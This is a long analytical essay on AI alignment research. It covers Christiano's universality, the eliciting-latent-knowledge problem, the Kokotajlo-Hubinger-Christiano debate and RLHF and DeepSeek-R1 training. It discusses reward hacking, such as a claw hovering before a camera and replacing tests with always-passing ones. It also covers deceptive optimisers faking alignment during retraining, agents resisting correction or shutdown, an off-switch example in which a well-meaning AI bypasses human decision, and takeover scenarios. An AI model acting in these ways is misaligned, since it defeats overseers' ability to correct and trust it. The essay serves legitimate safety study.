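If an overseer is universal, a short argument shows that her rewards point the system in the right direction. It has four premises:

1. Some utility function $U$ measures how good each action really is.
2. The overseer rewards each action $a$ with her honest estimate, $r(a) = \mathbb{E}^O[U(a)]$.
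3. She epistemically dominates the system, from our point of view.
4. The system always chooses the action with the highest reward, even in situations unlike those in training. In other words, distributional shift does no harm.

Suppose the system chooses $a_1$ when it could have chosen $a_2$, and the rewards are not equal. By the fourth premise, $r(a_1)$ is higher, so by the second, the overseer expects $a_1$ to be better. Let $\Phi$ be the information that she expects this. The third premise then gives

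$$\mathbb{E}[U(a_1) - U(a_2) \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^O[U(a_1) - U(a_2)] \mid \Phi\big] > 0.$$

We therefore also expect $a_1$ to be better, and learning what the system believes would not change our minds. If the system proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that will work, the overseer knows about the backdoor and rates the design lower.

The conclusion is about what we expect to happen, which is weaker than a claim about what will happen. A system could still trick the overseer by luck if it acts on an assumption that she considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano thought the weaker conclusion was good enough. People worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad, so a technique that removes those reasons addresses the worry, even if something bad happens anyway.

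Universality also depends on whose point of view we take, because an overseer is universal from a person's point of view only if she knows everything that person knows. Given what they know, Google's engineers might be right to conclude that their AI serves its users well, but a user might disagree because he knows something the engineers don't. Christiano considered this dependence a flaw in the definition and hoped that a better one would avoid it.

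The fourth premise is the least secure. Universality covers what the system knows now, and a policy that will misbehave when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't really know today that it will deceive anyone. Such policies need worst-case training, which also depends on an overseer who understands them.

### Universality in the 2018 design

Christiano then applied universality to a version of model-based reinforcement learning in which the system learns one distribution over world models and another over utility functions, then plans with an ordinary search such as MCTS. He saw two new problems.

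One problem is that a candidate world model might be malicious. A system that is uncertain about the world gives each candidate model a weight and raises the weights of those that predict well. One candidate might contain a planner with its own goals, which could predict well until the model's weight is high, then make one false prediction to steer the plan. Suppose this malicious model starts with a weight of 1% and an honest model with 99%. Each day the malicious model gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.65, and the honest model gives it 0.60. After 58 days the malicious model outweighs the honest one, and the warehouse uses it to plan deliveries.

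A universal overseer could prevent this in either of two ways. She could inspect the candidates and remove the malicious ones, since a malicious model knows its own goals and she would therefore know them too. Or she could supply a better prior, meaning the weights that learning starts with. Because she dominates the malicious model, her own models should predict at least as well as it does. If they gave each day's outcome a probability of 0.66, the malicious model's weight would fall to about 0.4% over the same 58 days.

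The other problem, which the parked pallet also illustrates, is that the utility function has to find the relevant facts in the world model. If the warehouse model represents only the position and motion of matter, it contains no entry for "broken goods" or "a worker in pain", yet it may predict exactly what would happen if somebody opened the boxes. Universality is necessary here because any fact the model knows could matter to the utility of a plan. Whether it is sufficient depends on what counts as knowing, which Christiano had not settled.

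If an overseer could do all this, she would also help the aligned system keep up, because once she understands why an unaligned system works, the aligned one can use the same strategy.

### Hidden training and persuasive mistakes

Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, asked what happens if a developer replaces a deceptive system with a lookup table that lists every input with the answer the system would have given. The table does no thinking, so there are few beliefs to attribute to it and an overseer dominates it easily, but it gives the same deceptive answers. Distillation could produce something similar, even though nobody will build an AI as a giant table. Hubinger concluded that the overseer may have to understand the whole training process, and that tools that made every part of the finished network transparent might not be enough.

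Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate but the process that produced it can be hard to dominate, and he said the definition should cover that process. This keeps the definition intact but makes it harder to satisfy. The overseer of the warehouse software would have to understand what happened over months of training as well as the network that came out of it.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who found informed oversight the most convincing application of universality, had two doubts about the rest. Perfect optimisation for the most convincing argument may find one that convinces people for the wrong reasons. The definition of universality allows this, because it requires only that we trust the overseer, and people can trust an invalid argument. Christiano hoped to limit the danger by limiting each person in the process to a small set of inputs on which people reason safely,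 and by having the process check its own work for manipulation. Shah didn't claim to understand the second safeguard well.

Even an overseer who can pick out the best-informed computation has to translate its beliefs into plain English, and those beliefs may be encoded as positions of atoms. Shah wasn't sure this step would work either. Two years later, Christiano made this problem the centre of his research.

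### The diamond in the vault

Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by the time *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) came out. The report describes a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and machinery that only an AI can operate. A learned model takes past video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. As in the 2018 benchmark, a reward model trained on people's judgments scores the predicted videos, and a search picks the actions that lead to the best one. For simplicity, the report assumes a brute-force search, but it notes that a more interesting system might add a policy, a value function and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

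The search may find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the picture in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that shares this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers honestly, the people judging the video can learn that the diamond is gone without understanding how the theft happened.

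The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" looks up what the predictor knows and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. They differ only when a theft would fool people, and those are the cases where people need the reporter.

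Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 videos, a perfect translator agrees with 99.8% of the labels and a perfect simulator with all of them, so training favours the simulator.

ARC's researchers tested each proposal in a game where a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case in which it would produce the wrong reporter. In the main test case, the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of facts in which arrows show what depends on what. The person's net has an entry for where the diamond is. The predictor's net might instead have an entry for what is at each point in space. A translator could check each point and report whether the diamond is in the vault, in the thief's bag or out of the country.

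The builder next proposed that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the video herself. Suppose she can think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and exploits the ninth. An observer who checks three of the other weaknesses sees nothing wrong and gives the wrong answer, so the translator has an advantage over a reporter that simulates him. The breaker replied with a reporter that checks all hundred. It passes training but misses an attack that uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

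The builder then proposed AI assistants that help people do science until they understand whatever the predictor understands. The breaker's answer depended on competitiveness. The report calls a solution competitive if it uses only a little more computation than training the unaligned benchmark, and ideally the extra computation is sublinear, as in Christiano's earlier test. Training by trial and correction may discover some things with far less computation than science needs to explain them. For example, an AI that predicts how a protein folds may need much less computation than one that can also explain why it folds that way. People might catch up with the predictor if computation were unlimited, but not within the limit for a competitive solution.

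To save computation, people could let training choose their new beliefs, much as in Christiano's scheme of searching for the most useful written notes. But the beliefs that predict best might not include the concepts "diamond" or "thief". People would have an excellent model of the video but no way to say what it implies about the diamond. The researchers call the task of matching such a model to human concepts "ontology identification". They also tried methods that penalise dishonest reporters during training, but found that these also fail in the worst case.

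The breaker can defeat a method with only one plausible case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that even the simplest method would produce a translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation. They insisted on the worst case because they feared that a method that works for AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with no time left to invent another. Their counterexamples therefore show that nobody had a method guaranteed to work in 2021, but they are little evidence of how often real reporters would mislead people.

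### Theory and experiment since 2025

The ARC researchers hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards clearly understanding why the problem is hard. Recent theoretical work has shown more about what is lost when an overseer is uninformed than about how to inform her.

Much of that theory concerns people who see only part of a situation. If people see all of it, and are more likely to choose an outcome the better it is, a developer can provably recover their true goals from their choices. The proof no longer applies when the AI sees things that the people don't.

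Partial information also changes the off-switch game, a mathematical model in which an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. A version published in 2025 gives the AI and the human different information. Suppose the warehouse software has exactly the same goals as the manager and is deciding whether to close an aisle to restack the shelves. Only the software can detect whether the shelves are overloaded, and only the manager knows whether a truck is due. The four possible cases are equally likely, and the invented values of closing the aisle in each are as follows.

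| | No truck due | Truck due |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves overloaded | +5 | +1 |
| Shelves sound | +3 | −5 |

If the software always waits for her decision, the manager allows the closure when no truck is due, for an average value of 4, and stops it when one is due, because the average would be −2. Overall, this policy is worth 2. The software does better, at 2.25, if it closes the aisle without waiting whenever the shelves are overloaded and waits only when they are sound. An AI with no bad intentions can therefore have a reason to bypass its off-switch.

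If the manager could see the shelves too, the software could always wait and the result would still be 2.25. More generally, an AI in this game loses nothing by deferring to a rational, fully informed human. This is close to what Christiano wanted from universality, and it doesn't depend on whom we trust. But the game assumes the manager already has the information, whereas ARC's problem is how to get it to her.

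Farquhar and colleagues' 2025 loan experiment shows that a gap in knowledge can develop between a language model and its monitor. The researchers could recognise the nationality hidden in the tone of the summaries because they had built the data, but a manager overseeing a system that had found its own patterns would not know what to look for.

A design called the Scientist AI is meant to avoid a problem very like the human simulator. Its designers transform the training data to separate facts from statements about facts. The system would then learn from a warehouse report that the manager wrote "the goods are intact", but not whether they are. If this works, a user could ask about the goods themselves and get more than a prediction of what a manager would write. The designers also keep feedback about later outcomes out of training, so that training creates no incentive for the system to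 steer events with its answers.

This distinction alone isn't enough for the design to avoid ARC's worst case. The system still has to learn what "intact" means for goods nobody has inspected, and two versions of the system could agree about every box people have opened but disagree about the rest.

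## Was model-based search a good choice of yardstick?

When ARC's researchers invented the SmartVault in 2021, they based it on the architecture of Christiano's 2018 benchmark. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3 (2020), a language model that could translate, summarise and write simple programs because it had learned to predict text. It had no reward function and didn't use tree search to choose its words. If developers were going to build powerful AI that way, alignment researchers were trying to match the wrong system.

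A system used as a yardstick must be concrete enough for people to work out where it goes wrong. It must be dangerous for reasons that also apply to other capable systems, or a fix for it will be of little use elsewhere. It must also resemble what developers will build, because nobody has to compete with a system that never exists. A chess program meets the first requirement but is harmless. "A superintelligence with unknown goals" may be dangerous, but the description is too vague for anyone to examine the system's parts or estimate its price.

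### Easy to criticise, hard to price

Christiano described his design in enough detail for critics to say which part goes wrong and for researchers to build small versions. MuZero (2019) combined a learned model, a policy, a value function and a tree search in one working program, so people could study how they work together.

The description is much less helpful for comparing the resources the two designs need. Christiano wrote that the design would need many more details to work well, and he gave no figures for the size of the networks or the number of plans that people would score. Without those figures, two researchers could agree on every component of both designs and still disagree about whether the safe one is competitive. If the benchmark needs 10,000 human scores, a safe version that adds 50,000 careful judgments needs six times as many, but if the benchmark needs a million, the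 same 50,000 judgments add only 5%.

### Which of its dangers carry over

Christiano feared that search would find plans that only look good, and that networks would learn the wrong goals. Both can happen without a tree search, because reinforcement learning is itself a kind of search that tries many behaviours and strengthens the ones that score well. The language model that hid applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries did not use tree search. Farquhar and colleagues also studied a coding task in which a system could earn a high score by replacing its program's tests with ones that always pass.

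The danger depends on how much freedom the training leaves. The manager could reward her software each quarter according to profit, without specifying how to earn it. Training would then reward any behaviour that raises reported profit, including false accounting. Or she could score every pallet movement by how closely it matches what she would have done, which leaves little room for surprises, good or bad.

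The quarterly reward is also much harder to learn from, since software that starts with random movements will hardly ever make a profit. Developers who use distant rewards need to guide the learning, for example with intermediate rewards or a good world model, and this guidance affects what the software is likely to find. Christiano's design combines distant rewards with a learned model of an open-ended world and a powerful search, so it has unusual freedom in how it earns reward and is able to use that freedom.

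Text prediction leaves a network much less freedom. Each prediction is scored only against the word a person actually wrote next, so the network can't improve its score by taking over a camera. It can still do harm, for instance by accurately predicting what a deceitful writer would say, but that fault differs from those in the 2018 design and needs a different remedy. Christiano's reasons for concern apply to systems trained on outcomes, and only weakly to one trained only to predict.

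One could still defend a yardstick that is more dangerous than the systems developers build. Engineers test a bridge with more weight than it will normally carry. Similarly, a safety method that works on a powerful search over outcomes should have some margin when applied to a less dangerous system. A hard case also keeps researchers from mistaking success on an easy one for a solution.

This defence assumes that the method transfers. A technique for repairing a reward model is useless in a system that doesn't have one. A hard case can also lead people to reject a method that is good enough. Suppose a method needs ten times the computation in the 2018 design but only 10% more in a language model. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the delay is 17 months for the 2018 design and less than a month for the language model. A researcher who looks only at the 2018 design might abandon a method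 that would be practical for language models.

Some people in the field now think language models are easier to align than the systems they used to worry about. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that certain earlier concerns don't apply to these models. Its author has become more hopeful over the past half-decade, mainly because of the models' properties and progress in aligning them, but guesses that the work is only about 10–20% done. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, judges most language models of its time to be "pretty well aligned", but as its title suggests, this doesn't settle how more capable models will behave.

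### What developers seemed likely to build

Model-based search was a reasonable choice in 2018. AlphaZero was the strongest example of a system that combined learning and search, and a year later MuZero showed that such a system could work without being given the rules of the game.

EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, needed less practice. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed it in late 2021, Yudkowsky cited a claim that it had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames. He put the result at the frontier of the "most AGI-ish part" of AI at the time. Christiano was less impressed because he thought nobody had tuned MuZero to learn from so little data. The result still matters for the benchmark because a warehouse offers far fewer chances to practise than a game does.

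GPT-3 was general in a different way from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's method worked for several games, but each trained network played only one. GPT-3 was a single network that could attempt many tasks without separate training for each. At the warehouse, it could have drafted a letter to a supplier or summarised a shift report, although nobody could have trusted it to plan a week's deliveries. Its developers needed a very large amount of text, but no simulator, reward model or millions of trial runs.

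Christiano's bet was still defensible. By his own bound, if model-based search had a 25% chance in 2018 and nothing else was more likely, a researcher who worked on it alone would have done at worst a quarter as well as one who knew the right architecture in advance. Keeping the yardstick unchanged as the evidence came in would have been a bigger mistake. The SmartVault still had the old architecture in 2021, but the problem it illustrates does not depend on tree search, because a language model may also contain information that its answers to users leave out.

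### Parts that developers could repair separately

The 2018 design might also be easier to repair than the systems that overtook it, because its world model, reward model and search are separate. Easier repairs would lower the alignment tax. If the software corrupts a camera, developers can check what the world model predicted and what score the reward model gave, then retrain whichever was wrong. Christiano's aligned version relies on this separation, since it replaces the two models and keeps the search. In a single network trained end to end, knowledge, preferences and planning may share the same weights, so a change that corrects one could damage another.

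This is a hypothesis, and the way the design learns counts against it. The policy and the value function both learn from the search, so they absorb whatever the reward model favoured. Consider a search that looks 50 steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.999 and the same reward at every step. The share of a plan's estimated return that comes directly from the reward model is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049.$$

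The value function supplies the other 95% or so of each plan's score. If the manager corrects the reward model on Friday evening, that share of the score on Saturday morning still comes from a value function that learned from the old reward model. More training would update the value function, but the software might act on a bad plan first.

Systems with less separation may also perform better. A learned model like MuZero's, which predicts only what planning needs, would give the manager no video to watch. A developer who insists on a world model that people can inspect may have to accept a weaker one, and that loss would be part of the alignment tax.

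To test the hypothesis, researchers could plant the same fault in two agents that perform equally well, one modular and one trained end to end. They would then measure how much data and computation it takes to remove the fault without making the agent perform worse. They would also have to check situations unlike those used in the repair, because a fix might only hide the fault. If the modular agent took much less data and computation to repair, developers could weigh that advantage against whatever performance they lost by keeping the parts separate.

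### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo argued that alignment schemes based on current methods face an awkward choice. He imagined that the best route to general intelligence was to evolve a population of giant neural networks in a varied collection of video games. The networks reach the level of a dog, then of a chimpanzee two years later, then of a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. A cautious team wants to train AI to win debates before human judges instead, and then use the debates to get reliable advice. The argument runs as follows:

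1. The most capable AI will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives in the best environments or on the best data. A system that lacks any of these will fall well behind.
2. An alignment scheme prescribes its own objective and environment, such as debates or the imitation of people.
3. A system trained within the scheme from the start will therefore fall well behind.
4. The alternative is to train the most capable system first and retrain it within the scheme afterwards.
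5. The first stage is likely to produce an optimiser with the wrong goals, which may pretend to be aligned during retraining in order to keep them.
6. A competitive scheme therefore has to create a misaligned system deliberately and then hope to correct it.

Kokotajlo offered the first premise as a conjecture. It is plausible for the 2018 benchmark, whose ability comes from long practice at producing outcomes that score well. Warehouse software that only copies the manager would not get that practice, and software that gets it first might learn to treat her later corrections as an obstacle.

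Hubinger replied that schemes such as amplification and debate depend on the assumption that training on language alone is enough to be competitive. If it is, the safe system and its rival can learn from the same kind of data. He thought the assumption was probably correct, because language contains enough structure for high-level thinking. Anything that can't be learned from language would not matter much if the main purpose of the first highly advanced system was to help build the next one.

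Christiano doubted that predicting text or human demonstrations would be competitive by itself, but he didn't think the only options were training from scratch and retraining. He imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together, with every update changing both, so that the question-answerer could always use what the agent had learned. The team would then never have to get a finished agent to cooperate. He also thought retraining had a problem even without deception, because a question-answerer added at the end couldn't use patterns learned from the main task. It would therefore have less information than the agent and couldn't supply a good reward.

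Kokotajlo asked whether joint training was competitive. For example, would AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time? Christiano thought it reasonably likely that an only slightly larger network could do both, and called this a key premise for the whole project. He also thought joint training could probably find such a network in only slightly more time.

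Shah, who summarised the post for his newsletter, guessed that even tasks from a completely different field would slow training by less than a factor of ten. Questions about StarCraft should slow it much less, since they depend on the same concepts as playing the game, and they might even improve the play. Kokotajlo was more sceptical, though he was also guessing. Another commenter objected that designing a scheme that works and stays competitive might be as hard as alignment. Joint training does not solve that problem, because a system trained to answer questions could learn to give the answers people expect.

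John Maxwell questioned whether the most capable systems would be agents. Several leading researchers expected progress to come from unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in data without labels or rewards. Maxwell took the lack of commercial uses for reinforcement learning as a sign that it was the weaker approach. Kokotajlo answered that twenty years earlier the same reasoning would have favoured symbol-manipulating programs, which had many commercial uses, over neural networks, which had almost none.

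Kokotajlo also suspected that text prediction might produce agents by accident. To predict what a person will write, for example, a network might simulate the person deciding what to write, and the simulated person might realise what is happening and play along until training ends. But he edited the post to concede that his dilemma would not arise if text prediction reliably produced systems that are not agents.

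He later added that this seemed "probably" true enough in practice. Pretrained language models probably weren't agents or aware of their situation, and he had doubted this more than he should have. His note weakens the fifth premise for systems that have only learned to predict text. But the dilemma can return if developers then train a language model heavily on outcomes, because that training may give it new goals before any alignment scheme is complete.

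### The return of learning from experience

In 2025 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they described agents whose rewards come from measurable signals such as costs, error rates or exam results. A neural network would select and combine these signals according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The reward would change over time in response to the user's reported satisfaction.

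Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning model-based reinforcement learning, accepts the forecast but rejects the plan for controlling such agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he writes that these agents have more in common with MuZero than with language models. The fitness agent could raise its reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off.

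Silver and Sutton hoped that user feedback would correct such faults. Today developers correct them by turning an agent off, changing its reward or environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent is good enough at planning, because the agent will treat correction as another risk and prepare for it.

He also argues that an agent might resist a correction even if the new reward were right, because it judges its plans by its learned value function. Similarly, people may avoid an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because their existing values count against becoming addicted. An alcoholic may even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but the same behaviour would alarm a developer who wanted to change an agent's goals through its reward.

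Experience with language models may be a poor guide to such agents. During pretraining, a model becomes more likely to write the words it sees people write, so it takes on human habits without having a goal of imitating anyone. An agent that sees someone queue for ice cream learns that there is a queue and what happens to people who stand in it, but whether it joins depends on the goals it already has. Byrnes concludes that such an agent could watch people and learn a great deal about kindness without becoming any kinder, unless its reward function made kindness worthwhile in itself.

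If he is right, a safety method that works because language models have inherited human habits could fail completely on agents that learn from experience. He estimates that more than 90% of alignment researchers work on language models, so few would be prepared for the change. This is a strong reason to keep studying the 2018 design. But his essay largely assumes the forecast is correct and focuses on its consequences.

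Agents that learn world models give the forecast some support. Gwern's *‘model-based RL’ tag*, a bibliography, includes DreamerV3 from 2023 and several papers from 2023 and 2024 that combine language models with planning or tree search. Dreamer 4 (2025), a successor to DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes thousands of actions. It trained on recordings of people playing and then practised only inside its own world model, not in the game, though it reached the diamonds in only a small share of its attempts. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned mostly from video. It plans a robot arm's movements by predicting where different actions would lead, and it could pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen in training.

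Each of these systems resembles only part of the benchmark. Dreamer 4 trains inside a world model but runs no tree search when it acts. V-JEPA 2 does plan as it acts, but only over short sequences and towards a goal given as an image. Neither uses a reward model that predicts how people would score a long plan. Their results suggest that learned world models can guide action outside board games, but are weak evidence that such agents will overtake language models at running a company or doing research.

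### Which system to match now

The leading general systems of 2026 are language models pretrained mainly on text and then improved with reinforcement learning. The developer DeepSeek tried adding tree search to a language model and gave it up. In 2025, Byrnes thought that language models owed their abilities overwhelmingly to pretraining. But he also saw a small, growing contribution from reinforcement learning in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, along with small but increasing amounts of what he called sociopathic behaviour. If reinforcement learning's contribution keeps growing, it will bring back the pressure towards high-scoring outcomes that made the 2018 design dangerous, even in systems without that design's separate parts.

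Christiano defined competitiveness relative to the best system anyone could build, so the yardstick has to change when the best system does. Aligned AI now has to match language models on cost and performance. The 2018 design remains useful for checking whether a safety method depends on behavior that a model learned from human text. Researchers could try the method on a small agent trained only on rewards, such as the one in the grid world with the camera. If the method failed there, developers might still use it on language models, but they would have reason to retest it each time they increased the share of reinforcement learning in training.

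Model-based search would become the main yardstick again if an agent that learned mostly from its own experience matched language models on a wide range of work at a similar cost. Silver and Sutton expect agents like this, and Byrnes thinks nobody has a good plan for aligning them yet.

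## How language models changed the system to match

In 2022 a forum reader asked what alignment training would look like in practice, and whether software would record a person's clicks while they ran a charity or people would rate an AI's written plans. The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton answered that it was hard to predict, but that the unaligned benchmark would probably be something like human feedback on diverse tasks, where the system attempts a task and people choose its reward. He thought a safer alternative might have to look fairly similar to stay competitive, though the reward might come from a more sophisticated process, or developers might mix in other training objectives.

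This is a smaller change than Christiano proposed in 2018, when the safe version needed a new world model as well as a new reward model. Hilton's guess has proved partly right. Language models did become the system to match, but developers have since added both rewards from programs that check answers and long tasks in which the model uses tools.

### Human feedback on diverse tasks

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described how a company might train such a system. Her imaginary company, Magma, wants a network called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex receives an image of the screen and produces a keystroke. Magma trains it in three stages:

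1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data.
2. It learns to imitate what a person would do after seeing the same things, so it no longer presses keys at random.
3. It attempts many kinds of task, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards a higher total reward by the end of each attempt.

The rewards come from people who judge whether an answer is truthful, from scores in games, and from compilers that find bugs in programs. If Alex gives business advice, its reward can depend both on how promising the advice sounds and on how well things go when people follow it. Cotra compares the evaluators to a boss who relies on sales figures. "Human feedback" therefore includes a good deal of training on outcomes.

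Cotra called this recipe a baseline because developers had already used every technique in it. A team with enough computation, a suitable untrained network and the money to hire evaluators could have started at once. She excluded feedback on a model's internal computation, as well as versions of amplification and debate strong enough to prevent a system from deceiving its supervisors. She admitted the boundary was fuzzy, because developers would adopt simple forms of these methods anyway.

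Alex doesn't need a tree search to choose its next keystroke. Most of the selection for good outcomes happens during training, when behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. But Cotra expected training to produce a system that makes its own creative plans, so the network may also do some search internally that developers didn't build in and can't easily switch off.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann based their analysis on nearly the same system. They assumed a single large model that is pretrained, then fine-tuned on a wide range of computer tasks with a reward function learned from human feedback. They expected a similar analysis to apply to model-based reinforcement learning with planning, which would include the 2018 design.

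Their examples cover all three of the failures that Christiano feared in 2018. He feared that a system would find plans that only look good. In 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a claw to grab a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it. This trick was equivalent to the parked pallet, and finding it took very little intelligence. He also feared that networks would learn goals that merely fit the training data. One agent was trained in a toy environment where it needed keys to open boxes and keys were scarce. When researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough. The third fear was errors in the reward model, and language models have produced text that a reward model scores very highly and people score badly.

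A 2025 update to the paper adds an experiment in which further training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct. More human feedback of the same kind would not fix this, because the people giving it have been misled.

Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead, the recipe kept working at larger scale, and developers took only basic precautions. She didn't claim that all three assumptions were true. She reasoned that evaluators make systematic errors, so a system that understands its own training can sometimes earn more by deceiving them. Penalties for the deceptions they catch may then teach it to choose ones they are less likely to catch. In her *Appendices* to the essay, she expected takeover eventually even if developers tested for unintended behaviour and trained it away. She thought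 that if people avoided a takeover, it would be because they had become worried enough to switch to another strategy.

### How alignment research became the baseline

Training on human feedback began as a step towards aligned AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post, Christiano defended his part in developing it. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn against its users too quickly for them to respond.

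The remedies Christiano favoured, amplification and adversarial training, also rely on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on such judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong afterwards. He therefore worked on the basic method first. It succeeded in simple settings in 2017, and an OpenAI team completed its first project with language models in 2019. He had hoped to finish that step in early 2018 and have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year.

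Developers then began using basic RLHF in ordinary products. A safer assistant now has to match rivals that already use it, so RLHF alone no longer sets an aligned system apart. This is only a partial reversal, because the 2018 benchmark already learned its reward from human scores.

Whether this research made the benchmark harder to match depends on how much RLHF improved the products. One critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of about $10 billion. Christiano replied that direct comparisons showed only a modest difference between a model fine-tuned on examples and a later one trained with RLHF. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, because it mattered more that ordinary people could easily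 talk to it.

Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He was judging his own work, and neither side could observe a world without RLHF. But if his argument is right, developers would probably have made most of the same progress by other means, so alignment researchers did not make their own task much harder.

He also doubted that going back to imitation would make models safer. He thought a model trained with RLHF was probably no more dangerous than an equally useful one trained by imitation, though he was uncertain and wanted experiments. If he is right, building an aligned system without any reinforcement learning reduces its performance for little benefit.

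Any alignment method that improves a product is likely to become part of the unaligned benchmark in the same way. Once everyone uses the method, an aligned system has to include it and also deal with the dangers it doesn't remove.

### Rewards from a program that checks answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program takes over part of the judging. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first trained a version called R1-Zero, without showing it any examples of good reasoning.

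For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with some reasoning followed by a final result. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the result with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding question, the program runs the code on a set of tests. The model also gets a reward for putting its reasoning and result in the required format.

The training algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer $i$, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

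$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

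Training makes the whole text of a successful answer more likely, including whatever reasoning led to it. The algorithm limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself. Unlike the 2018 design, it has no value function. Guo and colleagues thought it very hard to predict an answer's reward from its first half, because the model may later correct what it has written.

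Each training step used 512 answers to 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero had trained on about 5.3 million answers, and its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer. Words associated with checking and doubt, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce DeepSeek-R1, the researchers returned to the base model and alternated between examples and rewards:

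1. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning in a conversational style.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language.
3. They had the resulting model write many answers, kept the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them to fine-tune the base model again, together with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
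4. They ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, and in the last 400 they added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The rewards in the last stage came from learned reward models, as in RLHF, but some of the judgments came from a model instead of people. For helpfulness, the researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

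DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance at competitive programming fell. In the invented warehouse example, a longer search likewise found plans with better scores and less real value. DeepSeek limited the optimisation by using learned rewards only in the last 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, adds that such rewards are feasible only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

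Verifiable rewards largely remove the errors of a learned reward model, because a confident tone doesn't affect a program that compares two numbers. But they work only where somebody can write a reliable check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Some programming problems had no official tests, so DeepSeek used an earlier model to write candidate tests. The researchers discarded tests that rejected known correct programs, then chose tests that caught known faulty ones, though a new kind of faulty program could still pass.

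The danger of wrong goals is as great as before, because the reward depends only on the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* contains no evidence that its model had hidden goals, but the accuracy reward could not have revealed any.

### What happened to tree search

The DeepSeek-R1 team also tried to follow AlphaZero more closely. They prompted a model to divide its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model to explore different steps, and trained both models on the answers found by the search. They then repeated the process, hoping each round would improve the next.

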